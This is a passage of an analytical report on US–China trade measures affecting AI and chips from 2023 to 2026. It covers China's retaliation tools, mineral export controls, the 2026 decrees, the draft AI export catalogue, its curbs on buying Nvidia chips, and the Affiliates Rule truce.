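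| Distillation advisory | NSA, CISA and FBI | None; a public warning | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun, Z.ai |

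## How does China retaliate?

Since 2023, China has banned business with named foreign companies, punished companies that obey foreign sanctions, opened investigations, and withheld minerals that few other countries refine. Most of the harm has fallen on American defence firms and buyers of minerals, while American AI developers have lost little. As of early December 2026, Beijing had apparently not carried out its threat to retaliate for the remote access rule.

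### What each legal tool can do

China created most of its tools in 2020 and 2021, after Washington had put Huawei and many other Chinese companies on the Entity List.

| Tool | Who runs it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable entity list (2020) | MOFCOM | Ban a foreign company from trading with China or investing there, and deny its staff entry |
| Export control list (2020) | MOFCOM | Stop a foreign organisation from receiving Chinese dual-use goods |
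| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | Foreign ministry and other departments | Freeze a target's property in China, ban deals with it and refuse visas |
| Blocking rules (2021) | MOFCOM | Forbid compliance with a particular foreign law or sanction |
| Competition investigation | State Administration for Market Regulation | Fine a company or attach conditions to a merger |
| Cybersecurity review | Cyberspace Administration of China | Stop operators of critical networks from buying a product |

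MOFCOM can put a company on the unreliable entity list for endangering China's interests or for discriminating against Chinese firms, according to Paul Hastings' *China Expands Legal Toolkit to Counter Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*. A supplier that drops a Chinese customer to comply with BIS rules could be listed for discrimination. In March 2025 MOFCOM used the list to ban the American company Illumina from selling gene sequencers to China, then lifted the ban after the truce. In October 2025 it added TechInsights, a Canadian firm known for taking apart Huawei's chips, and barred Chinese organisations from giving it information.

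The export control list is the closest Chinese equivalent of the Entity List. It covers only dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, whereas an Entity List entry usually covers everything subject to American export rules. But the Chinese list generally bans their export, and exporters can request an exception only in special cases.

Beijing has mostly used the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law against arms makers. In December 2025 it sanctioned 20 American defence companies and ten executives over weapons sales to Taiwan. One of the executives was the founder of Anduril, which makes AI-controlled weapons. Few of these companies do much business in China, so the sanctions probably cost them little.

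Competition and cybersecurity reviews can do more damage because they affect companies that sell a lot in China. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, the American memory maker. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because its business there had never recovered. In December 2024, a week after Washington tightened its chip controls, the competition regulator opened a case against Nvidia over its purchase of the network equipment company Mellanox. The regulator announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025. Two months later the White House said that Beijing had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies.

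### The 2026 decrees

In April 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, began issuing a new set of decrees on supply chains and foreign sanctions. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) concludes that the first two, Decrees 834 and 835, mainly organise and extend tools that China already had. Three US government agencies took a darker view on 30 November, when they warned American companies about six decrees. Stan (2026), in *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*, and China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026) summarise the agencies' reading:

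- **Decree 834** can punish companies that harm China's supply-chain security, possibly including those that audit a Chinese supplier or try to rely on it less.
- **Decree 835** allows China to put companies that follow "unjustified" foreign rules on a Malicious Entities List, and allows lawsuits against them.
- **Decree 837** restricts transfers of capital, technology, data and technical staff out of China.
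- **Decree 839** treats critical minerals, including magnets, in much the same way as Decree 834 treats other supplies.
- **Decree 841** lets border officials refuse entry to people under Chinese sanctions and stop Chinese citizens who break export rules from leaving.
- **Decree 842** makes it easier to challenge the legal protection of foreign chip designs, and lets the state license a design without its owner's consent in a national emergency.

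Suppose a German company stops supplying American software to Zhipu because BIS would refuse a licence. Beijing could treat that as obeying an unjustified foreign rule, and Zhipu might be able to sue. If the company kept supplying the software, it would risk American penalties.

Decree 834 restricts the gathering of supply-chain information in China and applies to every organisation and person there, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China's New Supply Chain Security Regime*. This creates a further difficulty for chip exporters, because BIS expects them to find out who will use their chips. It is unclear whether China would treat those checks as a violation.

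So far Beijing seems to have used its powers to block foreign laws in disputes other than the one over chip controls. It has applied Decree 835 twice, both times against European Union investigations of Chinese companies, according to the US agencies. MOFCOM issued its first order under the older blocking rules on 2 May 2026, against American sanctions on five Chinese companies over Iranian oil, according to CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox*. A similar order against the chip controls would force foreign suppliers to choose between the two countries' laws. Many depend on American technology and would probably follow American law, which gives Beijing a good reason not to issue one.

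MOFCOM replied to the agencies on 1 December that the decrees were "defensive in nature", followed international practice and did not target any particular country. According to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026), MOFCOM also cited a survey in which 92 per cent of American companies reported profitable operations in China. The survey shows why companies stay, but it is weak evidence about the legal risk, especially since most of the decrees are less than a year old. Foreign executives are also concerned about the recent changes, according to ABC News' *Foreign executives' concerns grow over China as US warns of risks* (2026).

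### Gallium and germanium

China's power over minerals comes mainly from processing them. It produces about 98 per cent of the world's raw gallium, which manufacturers use in radar, radio chips and power electronics. It is also the largest producer of germanium, which goes into fibre-optic cable and infrared lenses.

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced on 3 July 2023 that it would require export licences for gallium and germanium, three days after the Dutch government published new limits on ASML's sales of chipmaking machines. The requirement took effect that August and applies to every destination. MOFCOM extended it to some graphite products in December 2023 and to antimony, a metal used in ammunition and flame retardants, in September 2024.

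On 3 December 2024, China tightened its export controls against the United States alone. The day before, the Biden administration had restricted sales of fast memory to China and added about 140 entities to the Entity List. Announcement No. 46 from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) banned exports of all dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes. It also banned, in principle, exports to any American buyer of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as industrial diamonds. Graphite exports to the United States faced stricter checks on the buyer and the intended use.

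Some of the banned minerals still reached the United States through other countries. Reuters found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, nearly as much as in the previous three years combined. China has trouble controlling what foreign buyers do with its minerals after export, as BIS does with Nvidia's chips.

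MOFCOM suspended the ban on American buyers in November 2025. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The ban on military users remains in force, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes. So an American maker of phone chips can again buy Chinese gallium if MOFCOM grants a licence, but a maker of military radar can't.

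### The rare-earth licences of April 2025

Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry. Small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, help strong magnets keep working at high temperatures. Makers of cars, missiles and precise factory machines need such magnets. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

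On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China's commerce ministry began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including samarium, gadolinium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, and for some magnets containing them. It processed applications slowly, though it did not ban exports. China's exports of rare-earth magnets in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run short of magnets.

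China required these licences in response to tariffs, and the requirement hit European and Japanese factories as well as American ones. It also gave MOFCOM detailed information about who buys Chinese magnets and why. The requirement remains in force, but MOFCOM has since made approval easier for some exporters with general licences, each of which covers many shipments to an approved customer.

### The October 2025 rules and the 0.1 per cent threshold

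On 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, MOFCOM announced much broader controls. They covered five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), processing equipment and technology, some industrial diamonds, and materials and technology for lithium batteries.

MOFCOM also claimed authority over goods made outside China. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export listed rare-earth products from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of a product's value. The listed products were chiefly magnets and the metal targets that factories use to coat chips.

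Suppose a Japanese company makes a magnet containing $1.50 worth of Chinese dysprosium and sells it for $50 to a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines.

- Chinese share of the value: $1.50 ÷ $50 = 3 per cent
- Threshold: 0.1 per cent of $50 = $0.05

The Japanese company would need MOFCOM's permission, because the Chinese share is 30 times the threshold. The usual American rule for foreign goods going to China applies only when controlled parts make up more than 25 per cent of the value, which would be $12.50 here. The company might still need a licence if it bought its dysprosium elsewhere, because MOFCOM also required one for magnets made with Chinese rare-earth technology, much like the American foreign direct product rule.

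MOFCOM would generally refuse applications for foreign military users. It set up a special case-by-case review for exports intended for:

- research on, or production of, logic chips of the 14-nanometre generation or newer
- the same work on memory chips with 256 or more layers
- equipment and materials for making or testing such chips
- research on AI with potential military uses

Nearly all the chips that train leading AI models are newer than the 14-nanometre generation. The Japanese magnet would therefore probably go through this review if the Dutch machine were going to one of TSMC's advanced factories. The AI category is even broader, since a model that writes good software could have military uses. MOFCOM could have used the review to slow the supply of American AI chips without naming Nvidia or OpenAI.

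MOFCOM suspended the October rare earth rules in November 2025, about three weeks before the 0.1 per cent threshold was due to take effect. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

### What is in force now

| Chinese control | Destination | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
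| Licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and some graphite | All countries | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use goods for military users | United States | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths | All countries | In force |
| October 2025 rules, including the 0.1 per cent threshold | All countries | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

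The truce also expires on 10 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research organisation, described the latest extension as a pause in restrictions aimed at the United States, "not an elimination of China's export-control regime" (Alaska Native News, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at MOFCOM's think tank, told Global Times that the extension showed goodwill and flexibility. Both descriptions are fair, because China has made trade easier for now but extended the pause by only two months, so it can soon restore the restrictions.

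### Ten American entities in June

On 22 June 2026 MOFCOM put ten American entities on its export control list. It said this was a response to the Pentagon's decision that month to add more companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, to its list of Chinese military companies. Guangming Online's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) names all ten:

- **Drones, robots, radar and components:** Red Cat Holdings, its subsidiary Teal Drones, Jaia Robotics, IMSAR and Aveox
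- **Larger defence businesses:** Ball Aerospace, Oshkosh Defense and L3Harris Maritime Services
- **Rare earths:** MP Materials and USA Rare Earth

Chinese companies may no longer send these entities dual-use goods. MOFCOM also forbade anyone in other countries to pass on dual-use goods from China to them.

The Pentagon's list grew by 54 names. Beijing listed far fewer companies, but its measure is stricter for the companies it names. Alibaba can no longer sell to the Pentagon, but it had little business there. Red Cat lost a source of parts, and its industry relies heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and magnets.

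MP Materials and USA Rare Earth are the most revealing targets because both are trying to build a supply of rare-earth magnets outside China. The US Defense Department became MP's largest shareholder in 2025. Cutting the two companies off from Chinese materials and equipment could slow their work and preserve China's power over other buyers, but it also gives the companies a stronger reason to find other suppliers.

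### The August package

On 5 August MOFCOM and other departments announced a larger set of measures in response to actions by two American agencies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, had restricted Chinese telecoms companies, testing laboratories, drones, routers and undersea cables, and then advanced robots and power inverters. On 31 July the Department of Homeland Security had added more than 40 Chinese entities to a list of companies it links to forced labour in Xinjiang. MOFCOM complained that this came a day after senior trade officials from the two countries had spoken by video.

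China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) and Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) describe the response:

| Chinese measure | Closest American measure |
|---|---|
| Case-by-case review of exports to the United States of drones, key components and related technology | FCC limits on Chinese drones |
| Suspension of factory inspections by American certification bodies for China's product safety mark, and sanctions on American testing companies | FCC limits on Chinese testing laboratories |
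| Ban on dealings in China with six American entities accused of supporting Xinjiang sanctions | The DHS forced-labour list |
| National security investigation of imported printers and copiers | No close equivalent, though the FCC had restricted other Chinese equipment |

The drone measure probably matters most for its effect on parts. Washington was already keeping many Chinese drones out, so China gave up little by restricting exports of finished ones. American companies that hope to replace them still need Chinese components, and case-by-case review lets Beijing delay any shipment.

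MOFCOM called the package "generally restrained", which seems accurate compared with what it could have done. It did not restore the suspended mineral controls or raise tariffs, and it only opened an investigation into printers. It also warned that further American restrictions would bring more countermeasures.

### The threat over remote computing

MOFCOM made a similar threat on 17 November, the day after BIS announced the remote access rule. It said China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). It also asked for talks. President Xi was due to host President Trump in Shenzhen within days (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026).

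A week after making the threat, MOFCOM extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban, which made things easier for American buyers.

On 30 November China announced new export controls on legged robots and related items, effective 29 December. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) reports that MOFCOM justified the controls by the robots' military uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and said it had notified other governments in advance. MOFCOM did not mention the remote access rule. The controls are also an odd form of retaliation because they burden Chinese exporters. *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026) reports that shares in Unitree, a leading Chinese maker of such robots, fell after the announcement.

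MOFCOM does not appear to have followed its threat with any measure that it tied to the rule. It may be waiting. Data centres with existing Chinese customers have until 17 February to get a licence, so the rule's main effects are still to come. Beijing can also let its mineral suspensions lapse in January without writing new rules.

### Does China's response match the American measure?

Chinese officials and state media present retaliation as a response to American aggression. Global Times' *Scaring US businesses in China with warnings to 'watch out'?* (2026) argues that Washington introduced restrictions first and that China responded lawfully. The dates often support the claim that Washington acted first, but China's responses match the American measures much less closely in subject than in timing.

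| American measure | Chinese response | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, December 2024 | Mineral ban, a day later | American buyers of minerals |
| Tariffs, April 2025 | Rare-earth licences, two days later | Magnet users in many countries |
| Guidance on chips for Chinese subsidiaries abroad, 31 May 2026 | Verbal protest | Nobody |
| Pentagon list, June 2026 | Ten entities barred from dual-use goods | Defence and rare-earth companies |
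| FCC and DHS measures, up to 31 July 2026 | August package | Drone makers, testing companies and others |
| DHS order against DeepSeek, published October 2026 | Verbal protest | Nobody |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures | Nobody so far |

The August package is the best example of matched retaliation, because China answered American measures on drones and testers with its own measures on the same things. China responded only with statements to the American measures aimed most directly at Chinese AI in 2026. After the May guidance, for example, Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reported a general complaint from MOFCOM about abuse of export controls, but no countermeasure. Beijing's limits on its own AI exports and on purchases of American chips may be part of its answer, but it has not presented them as a response to these measures.

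China seems to choose targets more by what it can withhold from them than by which industry Washington has just restricted. The American AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so a ban would cost them almost nothing. Chip companies such as Micron and Nvidia have had Chinese sales to lose, and Beijing has investigated both. Defence firms also sell little in China, but they need Chinese minerals and components.

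China could still hurt American AI by restricting materials used in its hardware. In February 2025 MOFCOM began requiring export licences for indium phosphide, a material used in the lasers that carry data between servers, and the truce did not suspend that requirement. AXT, an American company that makes indium phosphide wafers in Beijing, said in early 2026 that its sales had fallen short of its forecast because MOFCOM had granted fewer permits than the company expected.

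## How does China restrict its own AI exports and its purchases of American chips?

China has proposed licences for exporting its most advanced AI technology, blocked an American takeover of a Chinese-founded AI company, and limited foreign travel by some AI staff. It has also kept its companies from buying most of the American chips that the US government would have let them buy. Chinese companies bear most of the direct burden of these measures.

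### The draft controls of October 2026

Since 2001 China has kept a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. To export a restricted technology, a company needs initial approval before it negotiates the main terms of a contract, and then a licence. In August 2020 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) added software that personalises recommendations to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in the sale of TikTok that Washington was demanding from ByteDance.

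On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies. MOFCOM's *Announcement No. 48* (2026) lists 23 of them under AI, covering large models, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment, and MOFCOM had apparently not issued a final version by early December.

Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, an article in the Chinese magazine *South Wind Window*, sets out the criteria. The draft would ban exports of models trained on "core data", China's legal category for the data most important to national security. It would restrict models trained on "important data", the next category down. It would also restrict the core technology of any model that meets one of these tests:

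- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capabilities rank among the world's top ten.

A model at the first threshold needs about 2.6 times as much computation as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which would take Meta's cluster of 16,000 H100s roughly seven months. Chinese developers have less computing power, so many will probably reach one of the other thresholds first. According to Rong, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Rankings change whenever a rival releases something better, so a developer may not know whether its next model will need a licence.

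The criteria for agents are easier to meet. An agent's technology would be restricted if, for example, the agent could break a task into at least 20 steps with 80 per cent accuracy and complete 90 per cent of them. Twenty steps is not many for an agent in late 2026. The technology could also be restricted if the agent could coordinate 60 agents at once or choose among 200 outside tools, again with minimum success rates.

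The draft would ban exports of high-performing AI agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It would also ban exports of AI technology for writing and altering malicious software, but would only restrict exports of AI that helps find software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists some hardware technology, including technology for designing AI chips whose parts are stacked or placed side by side on a shared base.

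Parts of the draft resemble American rules. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations for closed models. Some Chinese researchers had called management of the catalogue "weak" and proposed three tests, modelled on the American system, for restricting a technology, according to a newsletter by the consultancy Trivium reproduced on the site Personal Learnings.

### Three ways to supply a model abroad

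In CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Export Catalogue* (2026), a MOFCOM spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The spokesperson's answers lead to quite different results for a developer that publishes a model, one that sells access to it and one that installs it for a customer.

If Moonshot wanted to publish the weights (the trained parameters) of a new model with 3 trillion parameters, it would need an automatic export licence. The controls exempt technology that is already public, but these weights would not be public until their release. MOFCOM says it would grant the licence almost as soon as a company applied, and after the release anyone could download the model without a Chinese licence. The burden on Moonshot should therefore be small, but MOFCOM would learn of the release beforehand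 and could later make approval harder. American law does not require developers to apply for a licence before publishing weights.

Baidu could sell foreign customers access to ERNIE 5.0, a closed model, from servers in China without a licence, because the model does not leave the country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats computing services in much the same way. The exemption also leaves Chinese developers open to distillation, in which foreign rivals train their own models on the outputs of Chinese ones.

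If Baidu installed ERNIE 5.0 on a bank's servers in Jakarta, it would be exporting restricted technology and would need an ordinary licence. Putting the same model on Baidu's cloud servers in Jakarta could qualify for an automatic licence, because Baidu would keep control of the model. This gives Chinese companies a reason to sell online access to their best closed models instead of handing them over, even to customers who would prefer to keep their data on their own machines.

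| What the developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not an export of the model |
| Provides a light version that runs on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Installs it on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
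| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Helps a customer use weights that are already public | Outside the controls, unless it adds unpublished restricted technology |

Automatic licences would also be available to Chinese companies that build and run their own data centres abroad, send chip designs to foreign factories or do joint research using foreign resources. MOFCOM promised extra help for exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

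Registration is the only part already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of the company that holds it. MOFCOM can also require registration in other cases. The rule covers exports already under way on that date. Companies must report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price, and must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. An open-weight licence lets foreigners use a model, so on a literal reading a developer may have to register before releasing an open-weight model.

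Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics pointed out that an export control is not usually a ban. Trade lawyer Ting Peng thought registration could affect investments and company sales as well as ordinary technology contracts, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

The draft is much milder than what officials had been considering. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* cites a Reuters report that MOFCOM met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limits on foreign access to both closed and open-weight models. Companies warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and hurt them abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Their objections probably had some effect, because the draft does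 not restrict the two main ways foreigners use Chinese models.

### Takeovers, relocation and travel

The rule on foreign owners looks like a response to Manus, a start-up whose AI agent became famous in spring 2025. That summer Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore. In December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said on 9 January 2026 that the purchase of Manus had to be examined under China's export control laws, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. In April, the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

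The case shows that Beijing can still act against a company that moves to Singapore if its founders built the technology in China. However, officials intervened only after the companies had announced the sale. Under the registration rule, a company with listed technology has to tell MOFCOM before a foreign buyer takes control. Manus might have avoided that rule by moving first and finding a buyer later, though the move itself could have required registration if it transferred the technology abroad.

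New rules on Chinese investment abroad took effect on 1 July. GMT Eight's *China's New Outbound Investment Rules Signal a Harder Line* (2026) argues that Beijing now wants to keep technology, data and talent within its reach as well as money. According to The Standard's *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips FT reports*, the Financial Times reported the same month that regulators had asked AI and chip companies how to stop Western buyers from acquiring leading start-ups.

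Beijing also requires some employees of Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies to get official approval before going abroad, according to a May Bloomberg report cited by Business Today (2026). Officials reportedly choose people by their importance to national technology goals, so a senior researcher may need permission when a higher-ranking manager does not. The restriction keeps know-how in China that a technology catalogue could not list, but it could also make Chinese companies less attractive to researchers who want to work with foreigners.

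### How Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20

Beijing has restricted purchases of Nvidia's AI chips through private instructions, customs checks and case-by-case approvals, and does not appear to have published a general ban. Most of the evidence therefore comes from press reports with unnamed sources.

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain whether its H20 chip had a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track or disable it. About two weeks earlier, Washington had said it would again license sales of the H20 to China. American lawmakers had also recently proposed putting location tracking in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any backdoor, and the regulator did not publish evidence of one.

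In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had angered Chinese leaders by saying he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

In September, the Cyberspace Administration told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's newer and weaker chip for China, according to the Financial Times. In October, the newspaper reported that customs officers were checking shipments at major ports to enforce the instructions.

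Nvidia's figures show how little it sold:

| Quarter ending | Chip | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 | $4.6 billion |
| July 2025 | H20 | None to customers in China |
| October 2025 | H20 | About $50 million |
| October 2026 | H200 generation | $2.4 billion |

Washington caused H20 sales to collapse between April and July 2025 by requiring a licence, but Beijing probably did more to keep them low after that. In August 2025 Nvidia estimated that it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if political obstacles eased. It later said that large orders had not arrived because of geopolitics and growing competition in China. Uncertainty over the US government's demand for a share of the revenue may also have delayed some sales.

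### State-funded data centres and the H200

In November 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese government guidance required new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects closer to completion. Reuters could not establish whether the guidance applied across the whole country. The guidance could affect a large market, because Chinese AI data centres had attracted more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021.

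President Trump approved H200 sales the next month, and Beijing's response was less consistent. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told its agents the chip was not permitted. Two weeks later Reuters reported that Beijing had approved the first purchases, allowing ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy a total of more than 400,000 H200s. But the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent did not come until August.

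Beijing rationed its purchases of American AI hardware in 2026, at least until Nvidia halted shipments in November. Sales in the quarter ending in October were about half the H20 sales of early 2025. Purchases had therefore continued, although *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) argued in May that years of American restrictions had taught Beijing not to buy American AI hardware.

### The competition case against Nvidia

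In 2020, China's competition regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox on several conditions. Nvidia had to keep supplying its chips and Mellanox's network equipment to Chinese customers on fair terms, and could not force them to buy the two together.

The investigation that began in December 2024 concerned both the competition law and these conditions. In its preliminary finding of 15 September 2025, the regulator concluded that Nvidia had broken them but did not say which conduct was at fault. Chinese law allows fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's sales in the previous year. Nvidia's sales to China, including Hong Kong, were $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, so a fine based on those alone could have reached $1.7 billion.

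American law barred Nvidia from supplying some of the products that Chinese customers wanted. If the regulator treated that as a failure to supply, Nvidia would have broken its promise to Beijing by obeying BIS. The regulator announced its finding while American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in Madrid.

### Retaliation, support for chipmakers or security?

Retaliation is the best explanation for China's competition case against Nvidia. The case began a week after Washington tightened its chip controls and nearly five years after the merger. The White House says Beijing agreed to end the case as part of the truce. Nvidia may have broken the merger conditions, but the timing suggests that Beijing also wanted leverage.

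Retaliation is a poor explanation for China's limits on buying American chips. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 just after Washington had allowed them again, and it rationed the H200 after another American concession. Lutnick's remarks may have made officials angrier, but a government that mainly wanted to punish American restrictions would not normally refuse the chips when Washington lifted those restrictions.

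The aim of supporting Chinese chipmakers fits these limits much better. The reported rule for state-funded data centres covers foreign AI chips in general, including those from AMD and Intel, and reserves part of the market for domestic suppliers. The same aim helps explain why officials told companies to stop ordering the weaker RTX Pro 6000D, which Chinese chips could replace more easily, but let them have some H200s. Beijing requires companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, so developers can use them while domestic chipmakers lose less business at home.

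The official security argument about the H20 is less convincing. If Beijing had strong evidence of a backdoor, it probably would not let its largest internet companies buy a faster chip from the same maker. It could still reasonably keep Nvidia chips out of sensitive government systems. A broader worry about depending on American supply is easier to believe, because Washington stopped H20 sales almost overnight in April 2025. That dependence is also a security reason to support Chinese chipmakers, so Beijing's security and industrial policy motives are hard to separate.

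Security also best explains the AI export controls. MOFCOM says they are meant partly to keep cyberattack tools away from hostile groups, and the proposed bans on malware technology and on models trained on core data fit that aim. The Manus decision and the travel limits suggest that Beijing also wants to keep valuable technology from American competitors. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the catalogue could prevent China's advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners.

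MOFCOM describes the draft as routine and not aimed at any country. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, saw it as a sign that the truce was fragile and thought Washington might respond with its own restrictions, according to China Money Network. But the draft would be weak as retaliation, because Americans could keep using Chinese models online and downloading published ones. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that this would let developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing gained more oversight of sensitive transfers.

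## Why did Washington hold back from listing DeepSeek?

The Trump administration probably held back from listing DeepSeek because it did not want to endanger its trade truce with China. A government committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department had not published the entry when Reuters revealed the decision in June 2026. DeepSeek was apparently still not on the list in early December. The administration became cautious in the autumn of 2025, when an American rule about subsidiaries helped set off a dispute that threatened rare-earth supplies to factories around the world.

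### The Affiliates Rule

Until 29 September 2025, a listing covered only the company that BIS had named. Its subsidiaries were legally separate and could usually keep buying American goods, as Inspur's server business did for two years. The Affiliates Rule, which took effect that day, automatically extended the restrictions to such subsidiaries, which BIS described as "closing the loopholes".

A company falls under the rule if companies on the Entity List own at least 50 per cent of it, directly or indirectly. BIS (2025) adds the owners' stakes together. Suppose two listed companies, Poplar and Willow, own 30 per cent and 25 per cent of an unlisted sensor maker called Maple:

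30 + 25 = 55 per cent

Neither owner has a majority, but their combined 55 per cent share puts Maple over the limit, so its suppliers need the same licences as if BIS had listed it. If the two owners' entries differ, the stricter terms apply. The restrictions also pass down a chain of companies. If Maple owns 60 per cent of a software firm called Aspen, Aspen's suppliers need licences too, although the listed companies' combined share of Aspen is only 0.55 × 0.60 = 33 per cent.

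A fixed threshold is easy to get around. If Willow sold 6 per cent of Maple to an unlisted investor, the listed companies would own 49 per cent, and Maple would escape the automatic restrictions. BIS would still expect suppliers to treat the remaining stake as a warning sign.

The rule applied equally to subsidiaries of companies on BIS's Entity List and its separate Military End User List, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). It also covered companies owned by some of the people and firms whose property the Treasury has frozen, but not companies in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff.

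MOFCOM said the rule affected thousands of Chinese companies. WireScreen, which tracks Chinese corporate ownership, estimated that it would raise the number of restricted companies from about 1,300 to about 20,000. Many of the added subsidiaries probably buy nothing American, so the larger figure overstates the commercial effect. The harder problem for suppliers was identifying the restricted subsidiaries, because BIS published no list of them. A supplier unsure who owned its customer had to find out or apply for a licence.

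### From the rule to the truce

The dispute went from the rule to a truce in six weeks.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September | BIS issues the Affiliates Rule |
| 8 October | BIS adds more companies to the Entity List, most of them in China |
| 9 October | MOFCOM announces its broad rare-earth controls |
| 10 October | President Trump threatens an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and controls on "critical software" from 1 November |
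| 12 October | MOFCOM blames Washington for the escalation |
| 30 October | Trump and Xi meet in Busan, South Korea |
| 1 November | The White House publishes a fact sheet on the deal |
| 7 November | MOFCOM formally suspends its October rules for a year |
| 10 November | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year |

On 12 October, MOFCOM complained that Washington had introduced one restriction after another since trade talks in Madrid in September, citing the ownership rule as an example. MOFCOM's own October controls borrowed the idea by also covering companies at least half owned by those on China's control lists.

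MOFCOM could hardly have drafted its six detailed notices in the ten days after the American Affiliates Rule. It had probably prepared them earlier and was waiting for a good reason to use them, which the rule and the new listings of 8 October provided.

China then agreed to suspend its October rare-earth controls worldwide in exchange for the suspension of BIS's Affiliates Rule, according to Squire Patton Boggs. The US suspension was to last one year from November 10, 2025, according to the White House fact sheet. China also promised general licences for some minerals, and the United States halved the 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl.

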